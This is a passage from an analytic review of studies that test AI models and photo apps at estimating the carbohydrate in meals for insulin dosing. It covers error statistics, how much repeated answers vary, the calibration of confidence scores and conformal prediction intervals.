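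The same model did worse in Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues' *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5* (2025), where its average carbohydrate error from a photograph alone was 11.7 g over 195 dishes. Some of that error is in the reference values rather than the model's estimates. Nutritionists had measured only 25 of the dishes, all home-prepared meals, and the error on those was 8.9 g. Another 96 came from the website Allrecipes, whose nutrition figures often didn't match the portion in the picture, and 74 came from a collection of meal photographs annotated by volunteers, some of whom had entered wrong quantities.

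### Large portions come out too small

In an older study, *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs* (O'Hara, Kent and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4 overestimated the average weight of small meals and underestimated that of larger ones, a pattern that average errors can miss. The study used 114 photographs of 38 meals typical of an Irish dietary survey, each in three sizes. The small meals weighed 408 g on average, and the model estimated 431 g. The medium meals weighed 581 g, and it estimated 426 g, slightly less than for the small ones. The large meals weighed 798 g, and it estimated 530 g.

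The ranking of meals by carbohydrate was more accurate, although only 39% of meals landed in the correct quarter, compared with the 25% expected from random sorting. No meal in the lowest quarter was estimated to be in the highest, or the reverse.

Fridolfsson and colleagues found that all three chatbots they tested also underestimated the differences between portion sizes. When one plate held 40 g more carbohydrate than another, ChatGPT-4o's estimate rose by only about 22 g on average. For someone who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, that shortfall amounts to about 1.8 units. The shorter prompts they tried early on gave even worse results, with estimates of a typical serving whatever the portion size. The set-up probably exaggerated the problem, because the vegetables were in front of the starch and hid more of it as portions grew.

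Newer models still compress their estimates, though apparently less. Lian and colleagues describe the effect as small, but they compared each error with the average of the estimate and the true value, which makes compression and random scatter partly cancel. A rough recalculation against the true value alone, using their published averages and standard deviations, shows ChatGPT-5's estimate rising by about 7 g for every extra 10 g of carbohydrate in the food, and NutriDish's by about 8 g.

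Even a good estimator would produce some compression. When a photograph leaves the portion size in doubt, the guess with the smallest expected error leans towards a normal portion, which is too low for large meals and too high for small ones. This reduces the average error but concentrates underestimates in the meals that need the most insulin. People who count their own carbohydrates make the same mistake, so an app with this bias would not correct it.

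### How a small average hides a large error

ChatGPT-4o's carbohydrate estimates for the 52 photographs had a mean bias of −1.3 g, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.8 to +5.1 g. With 52 photographs, an interval that wide implies that single errors had a standard deviation of about 23 g. If the errors were normally distributed, two thirds of them were larger than 10 g, and one in twenty was more than about 45 g from the mean. At 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, the typical dose would have been wrong by about two units, even though the average dose would have been almost exactly right.

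Totals also hide individual errors. *Feasibility Study of an Automated Carbohydrate Estimation System Using Thai Food Images* reports that the system's estimates for 20 photographs added up to 655 g of carbohydrate, 4% below the true 682 g, but seven of the estimates were off by 10 g or more. An accurate total is useful to a researcher studying a population's diet, but a person with diabetes needs an accurate estimate for each meal to work out the dose.

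A bias that looks consistent can also be a mixture. In *Assessing daily energy intake in adult women*, the photo app SNAQ gave energy intakes 23% higher on average than an interview about the previous day's food. Subtracting 23% from every estimate would not have fixed this. For 18 of the 30 women SNAQ was 49% higher on average, and for the other 12 it was 15% lower, so the correction would have made the second group's figures worse. (The interview relies on memory, so part of the gap may not be SNAQ's error.)

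In the Singapore study, the distinction between bias and absolute error matters most for composite meals. NutriDish's mean bias was nearly the same for single foods (0.8 g) and composite meals (0.7 g), but its mean absolute error was 4.1 g for single foods and 8.6 g for composite meals. The share of estimates within 10 g fell from 91% to 65%.

### Why the headline results conflict

*Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was equivalent to clinicians. The study used written descriptions of 124 invented meals instead of photographs, and gave exact amounts, such as 80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil. The model only had to supply the carbohydrate content of each food and add up the total. It did not have to identify foods or estimate portion sizes, the steps that cause most of the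 difficulty with photographs.

Since three of the studies tested ChatGPT-5, it is possible to see how much the input matters with the model held roughly constant.

| Study | What ChatGPT-5 received | Meals or foods | Mean absolute error on carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagaroli and colleagues | every food and its weight, in words | 124 | 2.7 g |
| Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues | photograph, ingredients and amounts | 195 | 6.2 g |
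| Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues | ingredients and amounts, no photograph | 195 | 6.3 g |
| Lian and colleagues | photograph only | 150 | 8.7 g |
| Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues | photograph only | 195 | 11.7 g |

The meals and references also differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the error on photographs alone is three to four times the error on exact descriptions. Someone who read only that ChatGPT-5 matches clinicians would expect far more accuracy than a photo app delivers.

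For equivalence, Zagaroli and colleagues required only that the average difference from the clinicians' values lie within 5% of the average meal, or about 1.7 g. The test didn't require answers to be close on single meals, though 98% of ChatGPT-5's were within 10 g. Claude 4 Sonnet had an average bias of only −2.6 g, but its 95% limits of agreement, the range expected to contain 95% of single differences, ran from −25 to +20 g. For meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, 46% of its answers were off by more than 10 g, even though it was given the weight of every food.

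The choice of foods matters about as much as the model. Lian and colleagues left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce because their portions are hard to judge by eye. These foods are common in Singapore, and apps have made large errors on them. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address cultural diversity* (2024) describes a test in which older apps overestimated the calories in beef pho, a noodle soup, by 49% and underestimated those in pearl milk tea by up to 76%.

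Studies disagree on whether more ingredients make a dish harder to estimate. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), a test that includes GPT-5.1, found that portion estimates got sharply worse as the number of ingredients rose. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of ingredients and the energy error. *OmniFood-Bench* measured errors in the weight of each component, while Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues measured errors in the dish's total energy, which can cancel if a model overestimates the rice and underestimates the oil. These errors don't cancel when calculating an insulin dose, because only the rice contains carbohydrate.

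### How much extra information helps

Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 the same 195 dishes with increasing amounts of information, which makes theirs the cleanest test of context. They first added facts that are hard to see in a photo: the type and amount of fat and sweetener, the fat content of dairy products, and the type of meat. The average energy error fell from 123 to 92 kcal, but the carbohydrate error fell only from 11.7 to 10.8 g. On the 25 home-prepared meals, the carbohydrate error rose from 8.9 to 9.5 g, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The added facts were mostly about fat, so it is not surprising that they barely improved the carbohydrate estimates.

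Adding a full list of ingredients with amounts to the photograph cut the carbohydrate error to 6.2 g, almost half of what it was with the photograph alone. With only the list, the error was 6.3 g, so a photograph adds almost nothing to a carbohydrate estimate for someone who has weighed every ingredient. The photograph did help with energy, lowering the error from 67 to 53 kcal, partly because it showed whether an ingredient was raw or cooked.

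A list of the foods without amounts is more realistic for daily use. In *Evaluating Large Multimodal Models for Nutrition Analysis*, Coburn, He and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 806 photographs from a trial that weighed what people ate. They gave the models combinations of the place, the time of day and a dietitian's list of the foods. Energy errors fell by about 76 kcal on average, and errors in carbohydrate, protein and fat typically fell by 2 to 5 g. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they report the best combination for each model, chosen on the same photographs. Still, typing "brown rice, lentils, yoghurt" takes a few seconds, and even a 2 g gain is twice the gain from the facts about fat and sweetener.

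A size reference should help, given the geometry of a photograph, but it is less clear how much. NutriDish's average error was 6.7 g with a standard plate in the picture and 9.3 g with a coin, but the two groups contained different foods. None of these studies photographed the same meals with and without a reference object, which would be a fair test. *OmniFood-Bench* attributes some of the largest weight errors to missing scale.

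### Beating the patient's own guess

Arguably, photo estimates only have to be better than what the person would otherwise enter, and people are often far off. Three studies compared people's estimates with those of apps on weighed meals. *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations* (Rhyner, Loher and colleagues, 2016) tested GoCARB, a research app that uses two photographs and a reference card the size of a credit card. *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation* compared the same app with dietitians on 54 hospital restaurant meals. *Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (Baumgartner, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) tested SNAQ and Calorie Mama on 26 meals from a hospital kitchen, with participants aged 16 and over.

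| Study | People | Their mean absolute error | The app's mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyner and colleagues | 19 with type 1 diabetes | 27.9 g | GoCARB: 12.3 g |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 53 with type 1 diabetes | 21.0 g | SNAQ: 13.1 g; Calorie Mama: 24.0 g |
| *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation* | dietitians | 14.9 g | GoCARB: 14.8 g |

The objection has some merit. GoCARB more than halved the patients' average error and removed their worst mistakes, which reached 200 g when they estimated alone. Experts don't do much better than patients. In O'Hara and colleagues' study, seven dietitians estimated the carbohydrate in 38 of the photographs and agreed poorly with one another, although three of them never estimated carbohydrate in their normal work.

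But the result depends on the app, and Calorie Mama did no better than the participants. It recognises the food and starts from a standard portion that the user can adjust, whereas SNAQ measures the portion. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the apps. Baumgartner and colleagues report in their abstract that SNAQ outperformed both the participants and Calorie Mama, but they give P > .05 for both comparisons, which would mean that neither difference was statistically significant. This may be a misprint.

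Whether an app helps also depends on the meal. The participants in these tests were given hospital food that they hadn't chosen or cooked. When the adults in Roversi and colleagues' study counted the carbohydrate in their own meals, the spread of their errors corresponds to an average error of about 9 g for meals containing 20 to 60 g. Nobody weighed those meals, but if the figure is roughly right, an app with an error of 12 or 13 g would improve estimates for an unfamiliar restaurant meal but worsen them for a breakfast someone eats every day.

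The apps in the table are also specialised tools that take extra measurements. None of these studies had patients and a general-purpose chatbot estimate the same plates, so the advantage of GoCARB and SNAQ is weak evidence about how well an app that sends one photograph to ChatGPT would perform.

Users don't always replace their own guess with the app's. In the randomised trial of SNAQ by Piazza and colleagues, participants rarely accepted the app's carbohydrate figure, even though their own median error in a picture quiz was 22.8 g. They entered a lower figure 47% of the time. After three weeks of use, 42% of those surveyed said the app's carbohydrate estimates were inaccurate, and 29% said it had made them more worried about low blood glucose. Users can't tell from an average error when to overrule the app, but a reliable range for each meal would at least help them see when its figure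 deserves less weight than their own.

### Whether anyone measured the uncertainty

None of these accuracy studies asked a model for a range or a confidence score and then checked it against weighed food. O'Hara and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 not to give a range. Its answers still contained warnings, for example that thicker butter would mean more fat, and one answer recommended a kitchen scale. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues told ChatGPT-5 to state any ambiguity, but they scored only the numbers. NutriDish's vision model produces a confidence score along with its list of foods, but Lian and colleagues don't report whether estimates with low scores had larger errors. They could have checked this easily, since they already had the true values.

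Several of the studies report 95% confidence intervals, which are easy to mistake for the uncertainty of individual estimates. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues report an average carbohydrate error of 11.7 g, with an interval of 10.1 to 13.5 g. This interval shows how precisely the average error is known from 195 dishes. Testing 2,000 dishes would make it much narrower, but the individual estimates would be no more accurate.

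Fridolfsson and colleagues suggest sending each photograph to the model several times and reporting the spread of the estimates as a range, though they didn't try it. Wang and colleagues built such ranges from 60 repeats per image, but without true values to check them against. Lian, in the separate study of food weights, asked a model for the probability that its total was within 50 g of the true weight.

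The published errors are enough for a crude range. For NutriDish with a standard plate in the picture, the 95% limits of agreement were −15 to +16 g. If the app shows 45 g, the true value should lie between about 29 and 60 g, or between 2.9 and 6 units of insulin at 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate. This range has the same width for every food, but splitting foods by type gives better ranges. The study's confidence intervals imply limits of roughly ±12 g for single foods and ±20 g for composite meals. An app could choose between these using its own list of the foods on the plate. Developers would still need to check the ranges on new meals, including the soups and sauces that the study left out.

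## One meal photograph sent to the same model hundreds of times

App developers can send a model the same photograph repeatedly to see how much its answers vary, without the weighed meals needed for a range based on past errors, which many of them don't have. If the model answers 30 g of carbohydrate, then 70 g, then 50 g, none of them is a safe basis for an insulin dose. In April 2026 Tim Street, who writes the blog Diabettech, measured this variation for ordinary meals. The spread revealed some dangerous estimates but not others.

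### 26,904 answers about 13 meals

Street sent 13 phone photographs of real meals to four models, about 500 times each, always with the same prompt, adapted from the insulin delivery system iAPS. He set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0.01, close to its minimum. If a model gives a possible next word the probability p, at temperature T it picks that word with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). At 0.01 the exponent is 100, so a word that was 10% more likely than another becomes nearly 14,000 times more likely (1.1^100).

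The answers should therefore have been almost identical, but they often weren't. Wang and colleagues point out that hosted models stay slightly random even under deterministic settings. A likely reason is that servers round their arithmetic differently depending on what else they are processing. This can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

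In the table, variation means the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. The gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest answers for one photograph. Street gives the gaps in units of insulin, at 1 unit per 10 g, and the table shows them in grams.

| Model | Median variation | Median gap | Largest gap | Dose errors on five photographs with good reference values |
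|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 9 g | 136 g | none above 2 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 23 g | 166 g | 37% above 2 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 29 g | 162 g | 12% above 2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 47 g | 429 g | 12% above 5 units |

The gaps look more alarming than the variation because they depend only on the highest and lowest of about 500 answers. When answers follow a bell curve, those two are typically about six standard deviations apart. A variation of 11% on a 60 g meal therefore means a gap of about 40 g, even though two thirds of the answers are within 7 g of the average.

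The largest gap came from a photograph of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 g of carbohydrate. The higher figure is the amount in about 1.7 kg of cooked rice. Street converts the gap to 42.9 units of insulin and calls it a potential fatality. That is the difference between two answers, and the error in either one is unknown because the paella was a restaurant dish and Street had no true value for it. Whatever the true value was, at least one of the two answers was off by 214 g or more, which is over 21 units. An app that sends one query would show its user a single answer, with no indication of how much the answers vary.

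### How much the dose errors depend on five foods

The last column of the table rests on much less evidence than the others. YeGoblynQueenne, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes the passage of Street's preprint that explains how he got the reference values. For a cheese sandwich and a soup with bread, Street used the carbohydrate figure on the bread's packet. He weighed a Bakewell tart, a bakery cookie and a breakfast burrito. He estimated the portions for a roast dinner, a chilli with rice and a stuffed pork loin, and judged everything by eye for some churros. The four restaurant dishes have no reference value.

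Only the sandwich, soup, tart, cookie and burrito count towards the dose errors. Each model answered about 2,600 queries on them, but the sample is still only five foods. Each food supplies a fifth of the answers, so a model that always got one food wrong and the rest right would have an error rate of 20%. GPT-5.4 overestimated the sandwich by 34 g on average, so the sandwich alone could account for more than half of its 37% error rate. The sandwich also contributes 6.8 g (34 ÷ 5), more than half, of GPT-5.4's 12 g average overestimate across the five foods. Street multiplies that average by three meals to get 3.6 surplus units a day, but errors on five foods are weak evidence for a daily total.

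Claude was the steadiest of the four models and had the smallest errors on the five foods, but this doesn't guarantee that its errors stay below 2 units. If none of its answers on those foods was off by more than 20 g, its highest and lowest answers for any one of them can't be more than 40 g apart. Its largest gap was 136 g, so that gap must come from one of the other eight photographs, where at least one answer was wrong by 68 g or more.

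More consistent answers weren't always more accurate. GPT-5.4's answers varied less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but they were off by more than 2 units about three times as often. An app developer who repeated queries and chose the more consistent of these two models would have picked the one that did worse on the five foods.

### The cheese sandwich

The sandwich contained 40 g of carbohydrate, with 20 g in each of its two thick slices of white bread and almost none in the cheddar. Claude repeatedly estimated about 28 g, and its 510 answers varied by only 0.3%, less than a tenth of a gram. Both Gemini models also averaged about 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g and varied a lot.

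The average squared error of repeated answers has two parts:

average of (Y − true value)² = (μ − true value)² + Var(Y)

Here Y is a single answer and μ is the average answer. For Claude, the first part (the squared error of the average answer) is 12² = 144, and the second (the variance of the answers) is about 0.007. Repeating the query measures only the variance, which is about one part in 20,000 of the total, so a 95% range built from the spread would run from 27.8 to 28.2 g.

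People make the same mistake, which suggests the photograph is part of the cause. In the Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, a commenter with long experience of counting carbohydrate would have guessed 10 to 15 g a slice. Another said a knowledgeable person would answer 30 g, the value for two slices of ordinary American sandwich bread. The bread was thicker than they assumed. A third commenter saw four slices. If GPT-5.4 sometimes counted four, that would explain its average of 74 g, since four slices at 18 or 19 g each contain about that much. This is only a guess, but it fits both wrong answers. Three models may have counted the slices correctly but assumed thin bread, while GPT-5.4 may have counted too many.

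Agreement between models is therefore not much better evidence of accuracy than agreement between repeated answers from one model. An app that checked Claude against both Gemini models would have found three matching answers, all 12 g too low. Adding GPT-5.4 would have exposed the problem, because its 74 g and the others' 28 g can't both be right. The average of the four models, 39.5 g, is close to the true 40 g only because GPT-5.4's large overestimate happened to offset the three smaller underestimates.

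Underestimates and overestimates also have different consequences. If a meal contains 40 g of carbohydrate and the user takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, an answer of 28 g leaves them 1.2 units short, which they can usually correct later. An answer of 74 g gives them 3.4 units too many. In simulations by Amorim and colleagues, each gram of error changes the average adult's glucose by 2.7 mg/dL, so a 34 g overestimate would lower it by about 90 mg/dL, and someone who started the meal at 100 mg/dL would urgently need sugar.

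### What repeating the query can and cannot catch

Querying the model several times helps with rare, wildly wrong answers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst answer on the five foods, which was 113 g too high for a meal of 34 g. But Street's conclusion that the spread of repeated answers is the only reliable signal of uncertainty is too strong, as his own results for the sandwich show.

Suppose one answer in 20 is wildly too high and the rest are close to the truth. If an app sends five queries and uses the median, the result is wildly too high only if at least three of the five answers are, which happens about once in 860 meals. The median of five answers therefore removes nearly all of the risk, and the app doesn't need to show the spread.

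The median fails when wrong answers are common for a particular meal. For example, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by more than 5 units. If those all came from one of the five foods, 60% of the answers for that food would be wrong, and the median of five answers would be wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than a single query. The spread would still be useful. If the other 40% of answers were close to the truth, five answers would include both right and wrong ones about 91% of the time, and the app could warn the user that they disagree.

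A low temperature can hide such disagreement. Suppose a model gives "28" a probability of 55% and "40" a probability of 45%. At a temperature of 1, repeated queries would return 40 g almost half the time, a clear sign of uncertainty. At 0.01, "28" becomes about half a billion times more likely than "40", so 40 g would almost never appear. 510 matching answers therefore don't show that the model had only one plausible figure. Street chose the low setting because it gives a model its best chance of being consistent, and apps may choose it for the same reason. To use the spread as a measure of uncertainty, it makes sense to try a higher temperature.

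A direct test would send photographs of a few hundred weighed meals to the model ten times each and check whether the meals with the widest spread of estimates also had the largest errors. Street's nine reference values are too few for this.

### The confidence scores

All four models always gave the confidence score that the prompt requested for each food item, and Street compared these scores with the accuracy of the estimates. The third column below is derived from his dose errors, so it covers only the five foods with good reference values.

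| Model | Mean stated confidence | Answers within 20 g | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | 100% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 63% | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.91 | 88% | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | at most 88% | −0.14 |

With a tolerance of 20 g, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks nearly calibrated, Claude looks underconfident and GPT-5.4 looks overconfident. With a tolerance of 10 g, all of Claude's answers for the sandwich fall outside the tolerance, so at most about 80% of its answers overall are within it, and its mean confidence of 0.80 looks about right or even too high. The comparison is rough because the confidence scores cover more foods than the errors do.

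The correlations are all close to zero, which suggests that the score does little to separate good estimates from bad ones. Even the strongest, −0.17, would explain less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. Claude gave confidence scores of about 0.80 to both the cookie, where its average error was 1.9 g, and the sandwich, where it was 12 g. Its average error was 17.3 g when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 g when its confidence was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than 0.9 to 86% of all food items, so its scores varied too little to distinguish much between estimates.

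Street calls Claude's score worse than useless. The result certainly gives no reason to trust the score as a filter in an app, but it is much weaker evidence about what the models can do, for three reasons.

The first is the small number of meals. Accuracy is known for at most nine photographs, and hundreds of similar answers to one photograph add little information about how confidence relates to error across meals. If each photograph counts as one observation, a correlation of −0.17 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to +0.56, so the model's confidence could be a moderately useful guide to its error or an actively misleading one.

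The reference values are another problem. Claude's average confidence was lowest for the churros (0.65) and highest for the crema catalana (0.92), a Spanish custard. These two foods would be the most useful for detecting a correlation between confidence and error, but Street estimated the churros by eye, and the crema catalana has no reference value. The 17.3 g error at high confidence probably also comes largely from meals with rough reference values, since Claude was never off by more than 20 g on the five meals with good ones. Some of that error may therefore be in Street's estimates rather than Claude's.

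The most serious problem is that a confidence score for a food item could easily mean confidence that the item is bread, not that it contains 28 g of carbohydrate. The churros fit this reading, because Street describes them as the food Claude misidentified most. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion adds that the reply format puts the confidence before the carbohydrate figure and the notes. A language model writes its reply in order, so unless it reasons beforehand, it produces the score before the carbohydrate figure the score is supposed to apply to.

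In this study, the accuracy of a model's carbohydrate estimate did not always depend on whether it identified the food correctly. All 510 of Claude's answers called the Bakewell tart a Linzer torte, yet none was more than 20 g off. Three of the four models always called the crema catalana a crème brûlée, which is nearly the same dessert, so the wrong name probably added little error. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported deli meat in the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers, but sliced meat contains hardly any carbohydrate. A model could also be rightly confident that it was looking at a cheese sandwich and still get the carbohydrate wrong by 12 g.

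Even if the score for each item were good, an app would still have to combine the scores. If a model gives 0.95 to the lettuce, 0.95 to the tomato and 0.5 to the rice, the average is 0.8, but the dose depends almost entirely on the rice. It would be fairer to ask the model, after it gives its estimate, how likely the meal's total is to be within 10 g of the truth.

### Whether the test was fair to the models

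A reader of Street's post complained that he had given the models none of the context a human would have. Street replied that plenty of people send only a photograph, and that a photograph alone isn't enough. Both points are right. Another reader always types in the brand and the food, and gets a narrow range such as 20 to 25 g. Coburn and colleagues found that errors fell when they added such context to the prompt.

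Context would have helped with the sandwich only if it showed how much bread there was. "Cheese sandwich, at home, lunchtime" gives no clue to the thickness of the slices. "Two slices at 20 g each" solves the problem but makes the photograph unnecessary. A third reader suggests always using the same plate and putting its measurements in the prompt. This would at least supply the scale, and might let a model tell thick slices from thin ones. Better information about size and shape may not be enough, though. Diabettech's later post about Carbetic, an app that advertises "3D scanning", is titled *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting* and again treats the sandwich as the food such apps fail on.

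Even when missing context excuses a model's wrong answer, it doesn't justify false precision. A model that can't choose between 28 and 40 g without more information can give a range that includes both or ask about the bread.

A second objection, raised by commenters on Hacker News, is that the models had to fill in a fixed set of fields and so couldn't reply that they couldn't tell. One commenter who had asked chatbots about food in ordinary conversation found that they always described the result as an estimate. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the models hide their uncertainty, but it is a much weaker defence of an app that uses the same kind of format, because the app's users never see the chatbot's usual warning.

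The usual warning probably wouldn't help much either. If every reply contains "this is only an estimate", the phrase doesn't distinguish the sandwich from the cookie any more than a confidence of 0.80 on both does. A warning is useful for dosing only if it appears more often, or in stronger terms, when the estimate is worse. Street's study can't show whether free-text warnings do this.

Other readers wanted a comparison with people. One commenter under the post conceded that people count carbohydrates inaccurately but argued that their answers vary much less. That may be true of one person looking at the same plate twice, but the study has no human answers to test this. Claude's errors on the five foods were all within 20 g, which compares well with the average errors of 21 to 28 g that people with diabetes made on unfamiliar hospital meals, although the five foods were different and probably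 easier to estimate.

Newer models have since replaced all four. A follow-up post on Diabettech argues that the latest ones still haven't been shown to count carbs better than humans. Street cites the April results in support of a warning from DTN-UK, a British diabetes technology network, about relying on general-purpose models for insulin doses.

### Two pictures of the same meal

Street sent identical photographs, but two photographs of the same plate are never exactly alike. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo, measured how much such differences affect the estimates. Their letter, published in *JMIR Diabetes* in September 2026, uses 20 pairs of images, each pair showing one meal. Ten pairs differ in camera angle and ten in how the dishes are arranged. The team sent every image 60 times to GPT-4o and 60 times to GPT-5.1, with deterministic settings and a prompt whose only context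 was that the meal was eaten in Japan.

Their formula for separating the variation between pictures from the variation within each one follows from writing each answer as Y = μ + ε, the picture's average answer plus a random deviation that averages zero. The difference between an answer to picture A and an answer to picture B is then

D = Y_A − Y_B = (μ_A − μ_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

Squaring this gives three terms. The first, (μ_A − μ_B)², is fixed. The second multiplies the fixed difference by the random one, so it averages zero. The third, (ε_A − ε_B)², averages the sum of the two variances, because separate requests are independent of each other. With E for the average over many requests, the result is

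E[D²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

Suppose the answers average 60 g for one picture and 70 g for the other, with standard deviations of 4 g and 3 g. Then E[D²] = 10² + 4² + 3² = 125, and the *root mean square* difference is √125 ≈ 11.2 g. Wang and colleagues divide such differences by the meal's average estimate to compare meals of different sizes. The average here is 65 g, which gives 17%.

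By the same formula, an app gains little from extra queries. Averaging five answers per picture divides the variances by five, so the sum becomes 100 + 5 = 105 and the typical difference falls only from 11.2 to 10.2 g. Even a thousand queries would leave it at 10 g, because averaging doesn't reduce the difference between the pictures.

Using a second photograph reduces the spread more than repeating the query on the first. If this pair is typical of the pictures someone might take of the meal, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 7.9 g around the average for all such pictures. Five queries on one photograph reduce it to 7.2 g, while one query on each of two photographs reduces it to 5.6 g. Wang and colleagues recommend combining several photographs as well as several queries, but warn that both take time and money and that taking more photographs also burdens the user.

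GPT-5.1 was less steady overall than the older GPT-4o. Its answers to any one picture varied about as much as GPT-4o's, but they changed more between pictures. Rearranging the dishes affected GPT-4o more than moving the camera did, whereas GPT-5.1 was about equally sensitive to both. Wang and colleagues suspect that the newer model reacts more strongly to small visual differences. An app that only repeated queries on one photograph would not have detected GPT-5.1's greater overall variation.

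Both models' estimates varied most for nutrients that a photograph hardly shows, such as salt and fibre, and less for carbohydrate, protein and especially energy. This is some of the best evidence that repeat-query spread reflects uncertainty, since the spread was wider where the photograph showed less. But this evidence compares different nutrients. For insulin dosing, the spread would have to distinguish hard carbohydrate estimates from easy ones, and the sandwich result suggests that it may not.

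Wang and colleagues measured precision, not accuracy, so a model that answered 60 g for every meal would score perfectly. GPT-5.1's greater sensitivity doesn't prove that its estimates are worse, since an estimate may improve when the picture changes, for example if moving a bowl reveals rice that was hidden behind it. In an earlier study from the same university, *Using One-Shot Prompting of Non-Fine-Tuned Commercial Artificial Intelligence to Assess Nutrients*, Ji, Waki and colleagues checked accuracy by comparing GPT-4o's estimates for 22 photographed meals with weighed food records. They found its performance poor overall.

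Waki and Lane, two of the letter's three authors, are executives of WaShiLa Health, a start-up that wants to sell this technology, and both hold equity in it. The results would do little to help sell a simple photo app, but they would suit a company that offered a more elaborate one.

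## Food-weight intervals tested on new cameras and new foods

Repeated queries did not reveal Claude's 12 g error on the cheese sandwich. Street found it only by knowing the true value. Conformal prediction uses the errors on meals with known values to set a margin for later estimates. The margin is provably wide enough if the later meals resemble the earlier ones.

In October 2026, Lian, at the University of Louisville, tested intervals of this kind on food photographs from unfamiliar settings. The intervals contained the true weight for 90% of dishes from the model's original cafeteria, but for at most half of the photographs from other collections and fewer than 1% of photographs of meal trays.

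### From past errors to an interval

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out the usual procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a developer wants 90% intervals and has 99 weighed meals that were not in the model's training data.

1. Run the model on all 99 meals and write down the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 16 g.
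3. Give every new estimate a margin of 16 g on each side, so that 50 g becomes 34 to 66 g.

With n labelled meals and an accepted miss rate of α, the errors are ordered from smallest to largest, and the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. At a miss rate of 10%, 99 meals give position 100 × 0.9 = 90, and nine meals give position 9, which is the largest error. Eight meals are too few, because the formula still gives position 9 and there are only eight errors.

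The proof adds the new meal's unknown error to the 99 known ones. If the new meal comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the margin. The argument works for good and bad models, whatever the distribution of their errors. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, point out that this is a weaker condition than statistical independence. A new camera or a new cuisine can still violate it.

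The 90% coverage is an average over the sets of labelled meals that a developer might have collected, so the coverage a developer gets from one set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 labelled examples, the true coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, it usually lies between about 83% and 95% with 99 examples.

An interval can be valid but too wide to be useful. The developer can scale the margin by any measure of uncertainty u. To do this, they divide each past error by its u, take the high quantile q of the results, and use estimate ± q × u for new meals. The spread of answers to repeated queries could serve as u, but Claude's error on the cheese sandwich was more than 120 times that spread. If over a tenth of the labelled meals were like this, q would exceed 120. The intervals would still have 90% coverage, but a meal with a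 spread of 3 g would get a margin of more than 360 g.

### The guarantee is an average over foods

The intervals can meet the guaranteed 90% coverage overall and still usually miss the true weight for one kind of food. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data.

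Developers can partly solve this problem by calibrating each kind of food separately, so that the margin for soups comes from past errors on soups. The guarantee then holds within each group. Each group needs its own labelled meals, at least nine for a 90% interval and preferably hundreds. The app also has to put each new meal in the right group, because a stew mistaken for a soup gets the wrong margin.

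A more automatic approach gives extra weight to labelled images that look like the new one. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) tested this on nine image collections, including one of food, in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*. The method shortened the list of candidate names for each image, but coverage remained about as uneven across classes as before. The task was to name what was in the image, so the result may not apply to estimating weight, but it is a reason to doubt that visual similarity alone will give each food the right margin of error.

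### One cafeteria and three outside collections

Lian's model learned from *Nutrition5k* (Thames, Karpur and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of about 5,000 cafeteria dishes. The Google researchers built each plate one item at a time, weighing and photographing it after every addition with a scale accurate to 1 g and cameras on a fixed rig. The overhead camera was always about 36 cm away. The weights are very accurate, but they all come from one cafeteria that served mostly Western food.

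Lian further trained DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, on 2,253 of these dishes to predict total weight from one overhead photograph. Lian compared it with two vision-language models that had no training for the task: Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model run with reasoning switched off. Lian asked both to list the foods and give a weight for each, then added up the weights.

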